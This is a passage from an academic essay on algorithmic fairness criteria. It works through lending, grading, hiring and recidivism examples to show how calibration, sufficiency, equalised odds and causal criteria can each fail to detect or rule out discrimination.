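Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that calibration within groups implies base rate tracking, since a calibrated score's average equals the base rate in every group. The reverse does not hold. In their example, three Asian people all score 5/6 and two of them have the outcome, while three Hispanic people all score 1/2 and one of them has it. Each group's average score is 1/6 above its base rate, so the averages differ by the same amount as the base rates. The score therefore tracks base rates without being calibrated in either group.

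Hedden's coin reader therefore passes Eva's test of base rate tracking, with an average score of 0.5 in each room. The test was not among Hedden's eleven criteria, and his example gives no reason to reject it.

One might hope that a weaker requirement than calibration would be compatible with equalised odds. The paper proves that it is not, even in a mild form of equalised odds that compares only average scores. Let f be the average score among people without the outcome. Let g be the average amount by which people with the outcome fall short of a score of 1. Equalised odds requires f and g to be the same in every group. In a group with base rate μ, the average score is (1 − μ)f + μ(1 − g), so the gap between the average score and the base rate is

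f − μ(f + g)

Base rate tracking requires this gap to be the same in every group. Since f and g are already the same across groups, μ(f + g) must be too. So either the base rates are equal, or f + g is zero and the score is correct for everyone. The same result holds if we use the ratio of average score to base rate instead of the difference. Anyone who gives up calibration to get equal error rates must therefore also give up base rate tracking.

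Sufficiency alone neither implies base rate tracking nor follows from it. Eva's driver example shows that a score can track base rates but fail sufficiency. A score can also satisfy sufficiency without tracking base rates. Suppose the lender with blue and green applicants halved all its scores. Blue and green applicants with the same score would still default at the same rate, but the average score would be 9 points below the base rate for blue applicants and 19 points below it for green ones.

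### Grades, job applicants and films

Robert Long agrees with Hedden about error rates and makes a stronger claim for calibration. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, describes a teacher who grades two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in both sections 80% of those Bs are correct. The teacher therefore wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 (10%) and to 4 of the 10 A papers in section 2 (40%).

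Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that being in his section made him four times as likely to be misgraded this way. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher grades both sections the same way. He argues that nobody can call a difference in some rate unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

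Long also imagines a court that uses risk scores to give money to high-risk defendants instead of detaining them. Equalising false positive rates would then mean setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

Long thinks calibration, by contrast, is necessary for fairness once the decision maker has chosen the right threshold. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would be wrong about 20% of the white defendants with that score and 40% of the Black ones. He adds that calibration isn't enough, because the threshold may be wrong or the score needlessly inaccurate.

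Whether the teacher treated Filbert fairly depends on how she made her Bs equally reliable in the two sections. If she graded without looking at the section, his paper would have got a B in section 1 too, and Long is right. But suppose she is equally likely to misjudge an A paper in either section. Her Bs would then be more reliable in section 2, where more papers deserve them. She could make them equally reliable by marking section 2 more harshly, and Filbert might then have got his A in section 1. The numbers in the two cases could be identical, so the equal reliability of her Bs does not show whether she treated him fairly.

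Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring example in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* raises the same difficulty. In the example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept most of the women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges every application without regard to sex, and it correctly assesses 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

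| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and approved | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but approved | 32 | 48 |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

The error rates are 10% for both sexes. An audit study, in which researchers send employers identical CVs under male and female names, would find no bias. Yet the committee's verdict fails sufficiency badly, since approval is much better evidence about a man than about a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that this gives men grounds for complaint. Suppose the committee gave every man a few bonus points, but not enough to make the two percentages equal. If fairness required calibration, men could still say the process was biased against them, and that complaint is hard to take seriously.

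This is Hedden's case of the unlabelled coins with sex in place of rooms. If the committee can learn nothing more about the applicants, it can make its verdicts equally reliable only by counting a woman's sex against her. Hedden's willingness to use group membership is much less comfortable here. A defender of calibration could rightly say that the committee should look for better evidence about each applicant, but that is a reason to improve its judgement, not to call it biased.

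The example seems to be the strongest case against treating calibration as a requirement of fairness. It also means that failing a test of sufficiency does not prove discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen is unsure which standard should apply to both algorithms and hiring committees.

Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the score. They adopt Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. In the cases they discuss, this amounts to treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, where acts of that kind leave the group worse off when they are common.

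In Loi and Heitz's first case, a service tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0. If the true chance of liking the film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. The service gives calibrated scores to women but not to men, so Bob wrongly watches some films and wrongly skips others. Equal error rates would not protect him, because some errors are worse than others. Watching a film on a wrong recommendation loses 0.8 on average if the true chance was 10%, but only 0.2 if it was 40%, and men might get more of the worse errors. Loi and Heitz conclude that the service discriminates against men.

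Loi and Heitz's second case is a judge who decides on parole. He uses different cut-offs for men and women to equalize the error rates, so the label "high risk" is not equally reliable for both sexes. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner he denies parole who would not have reoffended, and conclude that neither sex is worse off.

This case is less convincing. The scores behind the labels may be perfectly calibrated, so the case may show only that fairness doesn't require equal predictive values, which Hedden accepts. The harm is also equal only among prisoners who would not reoffend. Suppose the judge wrongly keeps 20% of these men and 20% of these women in prison, and that 50% of all the men and 30% of all the women would reoffend. He then wrongly keeps 10 of every 100 men and 14 of every 100 women in prison, so women as a group do worse. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that other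 ways of counting harm might lead to other requirements.

### Beigang's two problems and matched groups

If calibration matters in some settings and not in others, perhaps we should not look for a single criterion. Beigang (2022) takes this view in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* and distinguishes two kinds of unfairness, arguing that correcting one does not correct the other. A prediction is unfair if it contains systematic errors about a particular group, while a decision is unfair if it distributes goods in a way that conflicts with distributive justice.

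In a 2023 paper, Fabian Beigang also tried to reconcile the competing criteria by matching, which means comparing error rates and predictive values only between members of the two groups who are alike in the respects that matter. For example, a matched sample from each group of the first lender's applicants could contain 20 people with a 10% risk of default, 30 with a 20% risk and 10 with a 60% risk. In each sample, the lender's cut-off turns down 28 of the 46 people who would repay, and 12 of the 40 people it turns down would default. Error rates and predictive values are now equal across the groups because both samples contain the same mix of risks.

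Matching by score, however, assumes that the scores are right. Matching by anything else, such as income or past debts, requires deciding which differences between the groups a lender may consider. If green applicants earn less because employers discriminate against them, matching by income removes that disadvantage from the comparison, and an auditor cannot determine from the statistics alone whether it should be removed.

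### Hinsch's single criterion

Wilfried Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that one formal criterion settles whether a procedure is discriminatory. He worries that if regulators accept several incompatible criteria as equally valid, companies certifying their own systems under the EU's AI Act will go "fairness shopping", choosing whichever measure suits their business.

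His criterion is equality of predictive values across demographic groups. Write D = 1 when the procedure flags a person, for instance as a bad credit risk, and D = 0 when it does not. Then both of these must be the same in every group a:

- P(Y=1 | D=1, A=a), the share of flagged people who have the outcome;
- P(Y=0 | D=0, A=a), the share of unflagged people who do not.

In practice Hinsch would tolerate small differences. In the abstract he presents the criterion as sufficient for a procedure to be non-discriminatory, but in the body of the article he calls it an indisputable necessary condition.

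The claim covers only procedural fairness. Hinsch assumes that the procedure has a legitimate aim and that the data are reliable and representative, and he requires the procedure to be reasonably accurate. He treats the burdens it imposes as a separate question of distributive justice. A procedure that meets his criterion may still be unjust because it burdens some individuals too heavily or adds to an unjust distribution in society.

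Hinsch once favoured error rates and now thinks he was wrong. A false positive rate is the chance of a flag for someone known not to have the outcome, but if we knew that, we would not need a prediction. He instead looks at people the procedure has already flagged and asks how likely the flag is to be wrong, following Rudolf Carnap's principle that an estimate should use all the available evidence. In Broward County, a flag was slightly more likely to be wrong for a white defendant than for a Black one, although the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants.

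One objection is that people often know more about themselves than the procedure takes into account. For example, an airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can take the false positive rate as his own risk of a false alarm. Hinsch replies that security staff cannot be required to always act on what passengers know about themselves, and that a bank may be a better judge than the customer of whether he will repay a loan.

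His criterion also has a strength. Suppose a share v of flagged people and a smaller share w of unflagged people have the outcome. In a group with base rate p, the procedure must flag a share (p − w)/(v − w) of the group. If v and w are the same for every group, the share flagged in each group depends only on its base rate. This supports Hinsch's claim that a credit score with equal predictive values would rate women below men only if a smaller share of women than men repaid their loans.

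But the criterion is not necessary for fairness, because Hedden's coin reader is fair and fails it. Its predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, and its predictions of tails are right 87.5% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. People in room B do face a greater risk of error, as Hinsch could point out, but this is because of their coins. To meet the criterion, the coin reader would have to read the coins less accurately or treat the same coin differently in different rooms.

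Nor is it sufficient. Suppose a second lender has 40 red and 40 yellow applicants, knows their true risks of default, and makes these decisions:

| Risk of default | Red applicants | Yellow applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 20, approved |
| 20% | 20, approved | none |
| 40% | 10, refused | 10, approved |
| 60% | none | 10, refused |
| 80% | 10, refused | none |

Of the applicants the lender refuses, 60% in each group would default (12 of 20 red applicants and 6 of 10 yellow ones). Of those it approves, 20% in each group would default. The lender therefore meets Hinsch's criterion exactly, even though it refuses red applicants at a risk it accepts in yellow ones. If it instead refused every applicant with a risk of 40% or more, regardless of group, it would fail the criterion, because 60% of the red applicants it refused would default but only 50% of the yellow ones.

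Hinsch could reply by appealing to his other claim, that people who equally satisfy the relevant criteria deserve equal treatment. The second lender breaks that rule, but if Hinsch relies on it, equal predictive values are no longer the single condition. He could instead apply his test to the scores before anyone sets a cut-off. The test would then become sufficiency, which Hedden's coin reader passes. But the second lender's scores pass it too, so the test would miss the discrimination in that lender's decisions.

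The criterion also needs a list of groups. Hinsch rejects the law's lists of protected characteristics as the basis for telling fair from unfair treatment, and defines demographic groups broadly, as classes of people with shared attributes. Hu's argument then applies to predictive values too, because an imperfect procedure will have unequal predictive values for some grouping. To avoid condemning every real procedure, Hinsch has to specify which groups count, and the law's lists were one way to do that.

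COMPAS comes close to passing Hinsch's test by race. The predictive values for Black and white defendants differ by four percentage points for medium and high scores and by six for low ones. Hinsch does not say how large a difference he would tolerate. Even if these differences are small enough, the result counts only if arrests are a reliable record of who reoffended. Hinsch assumes that they are, and the Broward data cannot establish it.

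## A bank that scores applicants by postcode

A score can satisfy sufficiency and still deny loans to most of one group, even if every record of default is correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with an imaginary bank that wants to avoid lending to Black people. They assume that Black and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, and that Black applicants mostly live where defaults are common. The bank can then score people by postcode alone, ignoring everything else it knows about them.

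Suppose the bank has 2,000 applicants from two postcodes, North and South, and lends to anyone who scores below 10%.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | True risk of default | Postcode score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, clean payment record | 720 | 180 | 5% | 8% |
| North, missed payments | 80 | 20 | 35% | 8% |
| South, clean payment record | 100 | 400 | 5% | 20% |
| South, missed payments | 100 | 400 | 35% | 20% |

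In North, 90% of the applicants of each race have clean records, so 8% of each race default. In South, half of each race have clean records, and 20% default. The postcode score is therefore calibrated within groups, and it satisfies sufficiency. A score based on payment records, which gives everyone either 5% or 35%, satisfies sufficiency too. But the two scores lead to very different loans:

| | Postcode score | Payment-record score |
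|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 80% | 82% |
| Black applicants approved | 20% | 58% |
| Clean-record white applicants refused | 12% | 0% |
| Clean-record Black applicants refused | 69% | 0% |
| Loans made | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Expected defaults | 80 | 70 |

The bank could make 400 more loans and have ten fewer defaults by looking at payment records. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore say it engages in taste-based discrimination, the economist Gary Becker's term for giving up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. They compare its conduct to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods to exclude minorities.

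The bank could truthfully reply that it ignores race and also turns away 100 white people with clean records. But it turns away 400 Black people with clean records, and it has no business reason for refusing any of them.

Becker's definition covers an employer who is merely ignorant of how good some workers are, not just a hostile one. If the bank's analyst had used postcodes out of laziness, the scores and defaults would be the same. An audit for sufficiency can't distinguish the lazy bank from the hostile one, or either from a bank that uses payment records. In a 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend auditing an algorithm by regressing outcomes on its scores and group membership and checking whether the coefficient on group is close to zero. For the postcode score, it is exactly zero.

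The example depends on default rates matching within each postcode. Suppose instead that 70% of white applicants in South have clean records, compared with 50% of Black applicants. Everyone in South then gets a score of 18.8%, but 14% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants default. The score now fails the test, but the result is misleading. An auditor would conclude that the score overstates the risk for white applicants and understates it for Black applicants, although the bank still refuses 400 Black people with clean records.

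### Averaging away the differences

Postcodes are only one way to do this. A designer can sort the members of each group into cells by any rule and give everyone in a cell that cell's outcome rate. If several cells in a group share the score r, each has an outcome rate of r, so their combined rate is also r. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that every score of this kind is calibrated within groups. The designer can therefore sort one group finely and another coarsely, and the scores will pass however much information the coarse sorting discards.

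Whether averaging hurts a group depends on which side of the cut-off its average falls. The first lender's green applicants had an average risk above the cut-off, so giving them all the average meant refusing them all. Averaging can also protect a favoured group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), an earlier paper by Corbett-Davies, Goel and three colleagues, describes a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant. He detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. In both races 20% of defendants reoffend. He uses prior arrests and other information to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a risk of 20%. If 40 of every 100 Black defendants are at 10%, 40 at 20% and 20 at 40%, he detains the 20 at 40% and no white defendants, even though his scores are calibrated and he applies the same threshold to both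 races.

A designer can get a similar result less conspicuously by adding random noise to the data about one group. A model trained on noisy data can't distinguish well between members of that group, so its predictions cluster around the group's average. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* points out that an auditor who sees only the scores and outcomes cannot know whether the data were already noisy or someone added the noise deliberately.

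Corbett-Davies and Goel tried this in a 2023 paper, using health data from about 15,000 American adults. Their model predicts diabetes from age, body mass index and race, and doctors screen anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. With accurate data, 81% of Asian patients reach that threshold. When they blurred the age and body mass index of Asian patients, the scores were still calibrated, but 97% of those patients reached the threshold, so more of them would have an unnecessary blood test.

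None of this is evidence that real vendors throw information away on purpose, and the 2017 paper says its researchers know of none who do. But they found that COMPAS left some information unused. They trained an ordinary statistical model on the Broward County data, without race, to predict violent reoffending. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, their model ranked the reoffender higher 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. The difference is small, and some of it may come from training the model on local data, but checking calibration by race would not have revealed it.

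### Low, medium and high

Many risk tools report a band instead of a number, which gives a designer another way to hide unequal treatment. The designer can draw the bands in different places for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a graph, and a small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a bank knows the true risks of 100 women and 100 men, and sorts them into bands like this:

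| True risk | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40, low | 40, low |
| 10% | none | 10, medium |
| 20% | 30, medium | none |
| 30% | 10, high | 10, medium |
| 50% | none | 40, high |
| 60% | 20, high | none |

For both sexes, the default rate is 5% in the low band, 20% in the medium band and 50% in the high band, so the bands satisfy sufficiency. But if the bank refuses everyone in the high band, it turns down ten women with a 30% risk of default and lends to ten men with the same risk.

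An honest bank would put everyone with a 30% risk in the same band. If that band is medium, 22.5% of women and 20% of men in it default, compared with 60% of women and 50% of men in the high band. The honest bands therefore fail the test that the rigged bands pass. This is another case of infra-marginality, because the risks within a band are distributed differently for women and men. With only three bands the differences can be large, so an auditor should ask for the underlying scores before drawing conclusions from a pass or a failure.

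### Testing the decisions instead of the scores

Applying the sufficiency test to the postcode bank's decisions does not catch it. *The more the merrier* (2025) measures sufficiency in credit scoring this way, as the gap between two groups' outcome rates among people who score above the cut-off. For the postcode bank the gap is zero, because everyone above the cut-off lives in South and 20% of them default, whatever their race. The gap is 15 percentage points for the lender with blue and green applicants, even though that lender used true risks.

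*The more the merrier* also reports a view that sufficiency is inappropriate for credit scoring and that lenders should use separation instead. The postcode bank would fail separation because it refuses 78% of the Black applicants who would repay and 18% of the white ones. The payment-record score would fail too, because it refuses 33% and 13% of these groups. That gap is much smaller, but an auditor who saw only one of the two scores would have nothing to compare it with.

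A lender may still want decisions that satisfy sufficiency, perhaps because a regulator asks for them. Benger and Ligett worked out exactly when this is possible in a paper of February 2026. Let p be the default rate among people a lender refuses, q the default rate among people it approves, and μ the share it refuses. In a group with base rate π,

π = μp + (1 − μ)q

For a given μ, the lender makes p as high as possible, and q as low as possible, by refusing the riskiest people first. If it can refuse only some of the people with a given score, it draws lots among them. Mixing this rule with random decisions lets it reach any pair (p, q) on the straight line between that best pair and the point where p and q both equal π. Each group has its own set of achievable pairs, and the decisions satisfy sufficiency if the lender chooses a pair in both sets and uses it for both groups. Benger and Ligett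 prove that the rule with the lowest expected cost lies on the edge of the overlap between the sets, and they give an algorithm that traces this edge.

Suppose the blue and green lender breaks even on applicants with a 20% risk of default. It should approve everyone at 10% and refuse everyone at 60%. Each group has 30 people at 20%, and the lender should choose among them by lot, refusing one in seven of the blue applicants and five in seven of the green ones. In both groups, on average, 48% of the people it refuses and 13% of the people it approves would then default. The rule costs the lender nothing, since it breaks even on applicants at 20%. But a green applicant at that risk is five times as likely to be refused as a blue one.

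The same thing happened when Benger and Ligett applied their method to COMPAS. The most accurate rule flagged every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more. No simple cut-off matched the rule for white defendants, but 6 came closest. On other datasets the rules reduced accuracy only slightly, by 1.4 percentage points for US credit scores and 0.2 points for predicting Californians' incomes with sex as the protected characteristic. With more than two groups the sets may not overlap, in which case no rule that distinguishes between people within every group can satisfy sufficiency exactly.

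These results suggest that sufficiency of decisions is a poor basis for certifying an algorithm as non-discriminatory. The postcode bank satisfies it without trying to, while the blue and green lender can satisfy it only by using group membership to treat equally risky people differently, which is close to what the law calls disparate treatment.

### Why most accurate scores pass

Sufficiency of scores is much easier to achieve, because training for accuracy tends to produce it unaided. To work out how closely, Liu and colleagues define the sufficiency gap as the average difference between the outcome rate among everyone with a person's score and the rate among members of that person's group with the same score. If L is the score's average squared error, and L* is the error of the best possible score based on all the features and group membership, then

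sufficiency gap ≤ 4√(L − L*)

This is because a score with a large gap can easily be made more accurate. Suppose a score assigns a 20% probability to everyone in two groups of equal size, but 15% of one group and 25% of the other have the outcome. Moving each group's score five percentage points to its actual rate would reduce the average squared error by 0.05², or 0.0025. If a score's error is within 0.0001 of the minimum, no improvement of that size is possible, and the theorem guarantees a gap of at most four percentage points.

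The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a single group that makes up a share s of the population, the bound is 2√((L − L*)/s). With the same excess error of 0.0001, a group that makes up 1% of applicants could have a gap of 20 points. Liu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the gap shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of training records, whatever method the developer uses.

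A trained score will come close to L* only if the model is flexible enough, there is enough data, and the features contain most of what group membership would reveal about the outcome. COMPAS did not meet the last condition for sex, as its scores for women showed.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory by using logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict from census data which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by race and by sex, and slightly less so when the model left out race and sex. They were also nearly calibrated by age, education and working hours, and for combinations of race and sex. The sufficiency gap shrank as the researchers added training data or features, but the separation gap did not shrink with more data. They found roughly the same calibration in a model trained on the Broward County defendants.

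The theorem implies that an accurate score must be close to sufficiency, but a score that satisfies sufficiency may still be far from accurate. The postcode score's average squared error is 0.0153 above the minimum. At that level the theorem would allow a gap of 49 percentage points, but the score's actual gap is zero. Passing the sufficiency test therefore does not even show that the bank built its model competently.

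If nearly all careful lenders pass, and lenders that score by postcode pass too, a pass gives an auditor little evidence of which kind a lender is. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that calibration is a suitable standard of fairness only where we would expect ordinary machine learning to be fair given enough data, but a sceptical applicant disputes that expectation.

### Using all the information

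In an interview published by Gradient Flow, Corbett-Davies called calibration necessary for fairness but "not good enough". Corbett-Davies and Goel propose that the bank use all the information it has to estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, then apply one threshold to everyone. This would end the bank's discrimination against Black people with clean records and raise its profits.

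An auditor with access to the bank's files could run a better audit by training a second model on them and checking whether it predicts defaults more accurately, as the 2017 paper did with COMPAS. The second model would soon pick up the predictive value of the payment records. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* recommends inspecting the algorithm itself as well as its decisions, which would reveal the bank's reliance on postcodes even faster.

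The word "available" creates a difficulty, because a bank that never asks for payment records has none to ignore, and the auditor's rival model would do no better than the postcode score. Requiring the bank to collect more data means deciding how much it must spend, and on whom. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that a short list of features often provides most of the predictive power, so the cost need not be high. They also warn that the advice to use all the data has limits, as the example of arrests and neighbourhoods showed.

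### Requiring calibration in many more groups

Another remedy is to require calibration in more groups. The postcode score is calibrated for Black applicants as a whole, but not for Black applicants with clean records. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a score multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated in every group in some large collection. The collection might contain every group defined by up to four facts about a person, such as "Black, lives in South, clean record". For each group S and each score v, the average true risk of the members of S who score v must be within a small margin α of v, though the definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.

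The postcode score fails this test badly. People in South with clean records score 20%, but their risk is 5%. The method that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose for building a multicalibrated score repeatedly looks for a mismatch of this kind and corrects it:

1. It finds that people with clean records who score 20% default only 5% of the time, and lowers their scores to 5%.
2. It finds that the people still at 20% have all missed payments and default 35% of the time, and raises their scores to 35%.
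3. It makes the same two corrections in North, where everyone started at 8%.

The method produces the payment-record score, and the share of Black applicants who get loans rises from 20% to 58%. No step uses race, and the groups need not involve any protected characteristics, which may make the method easier to use where the law restricts decisions based on them.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also explain how a score like the bank's could arise without ill will. Suppose members of some community are, on average, unlikely to repay. A program designed to maximise a lender's returns may distinguish more finely among other customers, where there is more money to be made, and give everyone in that community the same low chance of repaying. Members who would have repaid lose out, and a check for ordinary calibration does not detect the problem.

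Hébert-Johnson and colleagues agree with Hu that calibration in every possible group would require perfect predictions. If an auditor later finds a set of people who did better than predicted, the program may have missed a pattern in the data, or those people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only in groups that somebody could have identified from the data beforehand. That seems a reasonable limit, but whoever sets the test still chooses the groups. If the bank chooses only groups defined by combinations of race and postcode, its postcode score is multicalibrated.

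The number of records the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups in the collection, and the lender loses almost no accuracy. If the corrections change the scores a lot, accuracy improves. But halving the margin α for greater precision raises the bound on the number of records about 45-fold. The basic method must also search through every group, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, there is no quick way to do this for some collections.

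Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say plainly that multicalibration addresses bias that enters while a program learns from data, not unfairness in the data themselves, so they do not offer it as a complete guarantee against discrimination. If the bank has rarely lent in South, it may have too few records to tell good risks from bad ones there. If it has not recorded anything that distinguishes them, no collection of groups will help. And if people in South miss payments because employers have long paid them less, a multicalibrated score will accurately put their risk at 35% and the bank will refuse them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow that preferential treatment may be justified then, but a lender would have to decide on it separately, because the score already satisfies multicalibration.

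## Two populations with the same figures and different causes

An auditor could catch the postcode bank by finding a better predictor in the bank's own files. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) constructs a case where that would not work. Two scores are both as accurate as the data allow, and only one seems to discriminate, but any figure an auditor could calculate from the scores, groups and outcomes is the same for both.

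Their proof uses continuous scores, but a version with whole numbers is easier to follow. Suppose two banks in different towns each lend to 700 purple and 1,100 orange applicants and wait to see who defaults. Their records are identical:

| Score | Purple applicants | Purple defaults | Orange applicants | Orange defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 600 | 120 |
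| 36% | 0 | 0 | 500 | 180 |
| All | 700 | 100 | 1,100 | 300 |

The profiling bank knows each applicant's group and whether they have ever missed a bill. In its town, something the bank can't observe makes orange people more likely to default. In both groups, 60% of people who will default have missed a bill, compared with 40% of people who will repay. Among purple applicants, 60 of the 100 who will default and 240 of the 600 who will repay have missed a bill, so a purple applicant with a missed bill has a 60 in 300, or 20%, chance of defaulting. The same calculation gives 10% for purple applicants who have never missed a bill, 36% for orange applicants who have, and 20% for orange applicants who haven't. The bank uses these figures as its scores, so an orange applicant who has never missed a bill gets the same score as a purple applicant who has.

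The savings bank considers only applicants' savings. In its town, people with high savings default 10% of the time, those with middling savings 20% and those with low savings 36%, whichever group they belong to. Purple applicants are richer than orange applicants. Among purple applicants, 400 have high savings and 300 have middling savings, while among orange applicants, 600 have middling savings and 500 have low savings.

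The causal chain is group → default → missed bills in the profiling bank's town and group → savings → default in the savings bank's town. Hardt and colleagues think a score like the profiling bank's amounts to profiling, but they see nothing directly discriminatory in scoring people by their wealth.

### Why the figures coincide

A score that satisfies sufficiency has a simple joint distribution:

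P(A, R, Y) = P(A) · P(R | A) · P(Y | R)

The three factors are the sizes of the groups, the spread of scores within each group, and the default rate at each score. The profiling bank's score satisfies sufficiency because it is each applicant's risk given everything the bank knows. To construct the savings bank's town, we take the same two groups, spread savings within each group exactly as the scores were spread, and let savings determine the chance of default, with the same rate at each level of savings as at the matching score. All three factors are then the same for both banks.

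Hardt and colleagues do this with bell curves, writing both group A and outcome Y as 1 or −1. In the profiling story, the chance of outcome y in group a is 1/(1 + e^(−2ay)), and the bank observes a feature X₂ that equals the outcome plus random noise. The best score is A + X₂, and the chance that Y = 1 at score r is 1/(1 + e^(−2r)). In the savings story, a feature X₃ has the same distribution within each group as A + X₂ had in the profiling story. X₃ causes the outcome, and the chance that Y = 1 when X₃ = r is also 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

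The same construction works for any score that satisfies sufficiency, because one can always suppose that the score measures a legitimate trait, such as savings, and that this trait is the only link between group and outcome. Passing the test therefore shows that the figures are consistent with a non-discriminatory explanation, but not that the explanation is true.

Extra columns of data may not help. Suppose the auditor's file lists savings and missed bills. Purple applicants with no missed bills all have high savings, orange applicants with missed bills all have low savings, and everyone else has middling savings. This file fits both causal stories. Reading the bank's program would help if the program used group membership openly, but the profiling bank could use a stand-in, such as the language applicants speak at home. The auditor would then need to know what that column means, which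 is information no statistic contains.

Any criterion that depends only on these figures must give the same result for both banks. Both scores pass sufficiency and fail separation and independence. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed separation in the same paper, concede that its inability to distinguish the two banks may be a shortcoming. The profiling bank can satisfy separation by scoring people on missed bills alone, which seems an improvement. At the savings bank, the same correction would rank orange applicants with middling savings ahead of purple ones, although their risks are equal. Hardt and colleagues criticize sufficiency more strongly. They see it as a sign that a score makes full use of group membership to predict outcomes, not as a protection against discrimination.

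The argument depends on the two banks deserving different verdicts. Hedden, who would rather use group membership than give up calibration, might accept both scores. But a certificate of non-discrimination has to rule out disparate treatment, and only the profiling bank bases its decisions on group membership.

### What the figures can still rule out

Observational criteria can still provide evidence. If orange applicants with middling savings had defaulted more often than purple ones, the auditor could have ruled out savings as the only link between group and default.

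*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) makes this kind of reasoning systematic by statistically testing each notion of fairness as a hypothesis about causes. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of female than male graduate applicants, but women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Suppose that sex can affect admission only directly or through the choice of department, and that nothing else influences both the choice and the decision. If sex has no direct effect, each department must admit men and women at the same rate, a prediction that the records can refute. Equal rates would not show whether the university had underfunded the departments that women preferred, because a model of individual applicants has no variable for university policy.

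### Counterfactual fairness and unfair paths

Since the two banks differ only in their causes, a natural response is to define fairness in causal terms. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on fairness in educational and psychological testing, defends this approach because it can help explain how unfairness arises and lets researchers ask how a person would have done in another group.

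To answer such a question, researchers use a structural causal model, which gives each variable as a function of other variables and random noise. They infer the noise from what they know about the person, change the person's group, and recalculate everything that depends on it. A score is counterfactually fair, in the definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, if this change makes no difference to it. If R_b is the score a person would have had in group b, then for people in group a with features x,

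P(R_b = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R_a = r | X = x, A = a)

Mitchell and colleagues list stronger and weaker versions. The strongest requires every individual's decision to stay the same, a weaker one requires this only on average among people with the same data, and the weakest requires it only on average over the whole population.

Both banks fail the strongest version. At the profiling bank, an orange applicant with a clean record scores 20%, but would score 10% if they were purple with the same record. At the savings bank, suppose being purple instead of orange raises a person's savings by one level. An orange applicant with middling savings scores 20%, but if they had been purple, they would have had high savings and scored 10%.

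The savings bank could pass by ignoring the part of people's savings that comes from their group. It would put purple applicants with high savings and orange applicants with middling savings in one class, where 16% default, and everyone else in another, where 30% default. A purple applicant with middling savings would score 30% and an orange applicant with the same savings would score 16%, though each has a 20% risk of default.

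Path-based criteria object only to some of the routes by which group affects a score. *PC-Fairness* (2019) defines a path-specific counterfactual effect, PCE, as the effect of changing someone's group from s₀ to s₁ along a chosen set of paths π, given known facts o about them. The score is fair if

PCE_π(s₁, s₀ | o) = 0

The chosen set might contain only the direct path from group to score, or every path through a "redlining attribute", meaning one that lenders may not legally rely on. To test the direct path, we change an applicant's group and hold everything else fixed. For an orange applicant with a clean record, the profiling bank's score falls from 20% to 10%. The savings bank's scores do not change. This criterion therefore distinguishes the two banks, which no observational criterion can do. But it clears the savings bank only if savings are a proper basis for lending. If savings count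 as a redlining attribute, an auditor must also test the path through them, and the savings bank fails that test.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) divides the effect of race on a recidivism score in the same way. The direct effect is the effect of race on the score when the defendant's prior record stays fixed, and the indirect effect is the effect race has by changing that record. Data often cannot determine such effects exactly, so the paper estimates the range of values they could have.

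### Choosing the causal graph

The two banks' figures fit more than one causal graph, so an auditor has to supply the graph from outside the data. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) makes this objection to path-based methods, which assume the graph is known.

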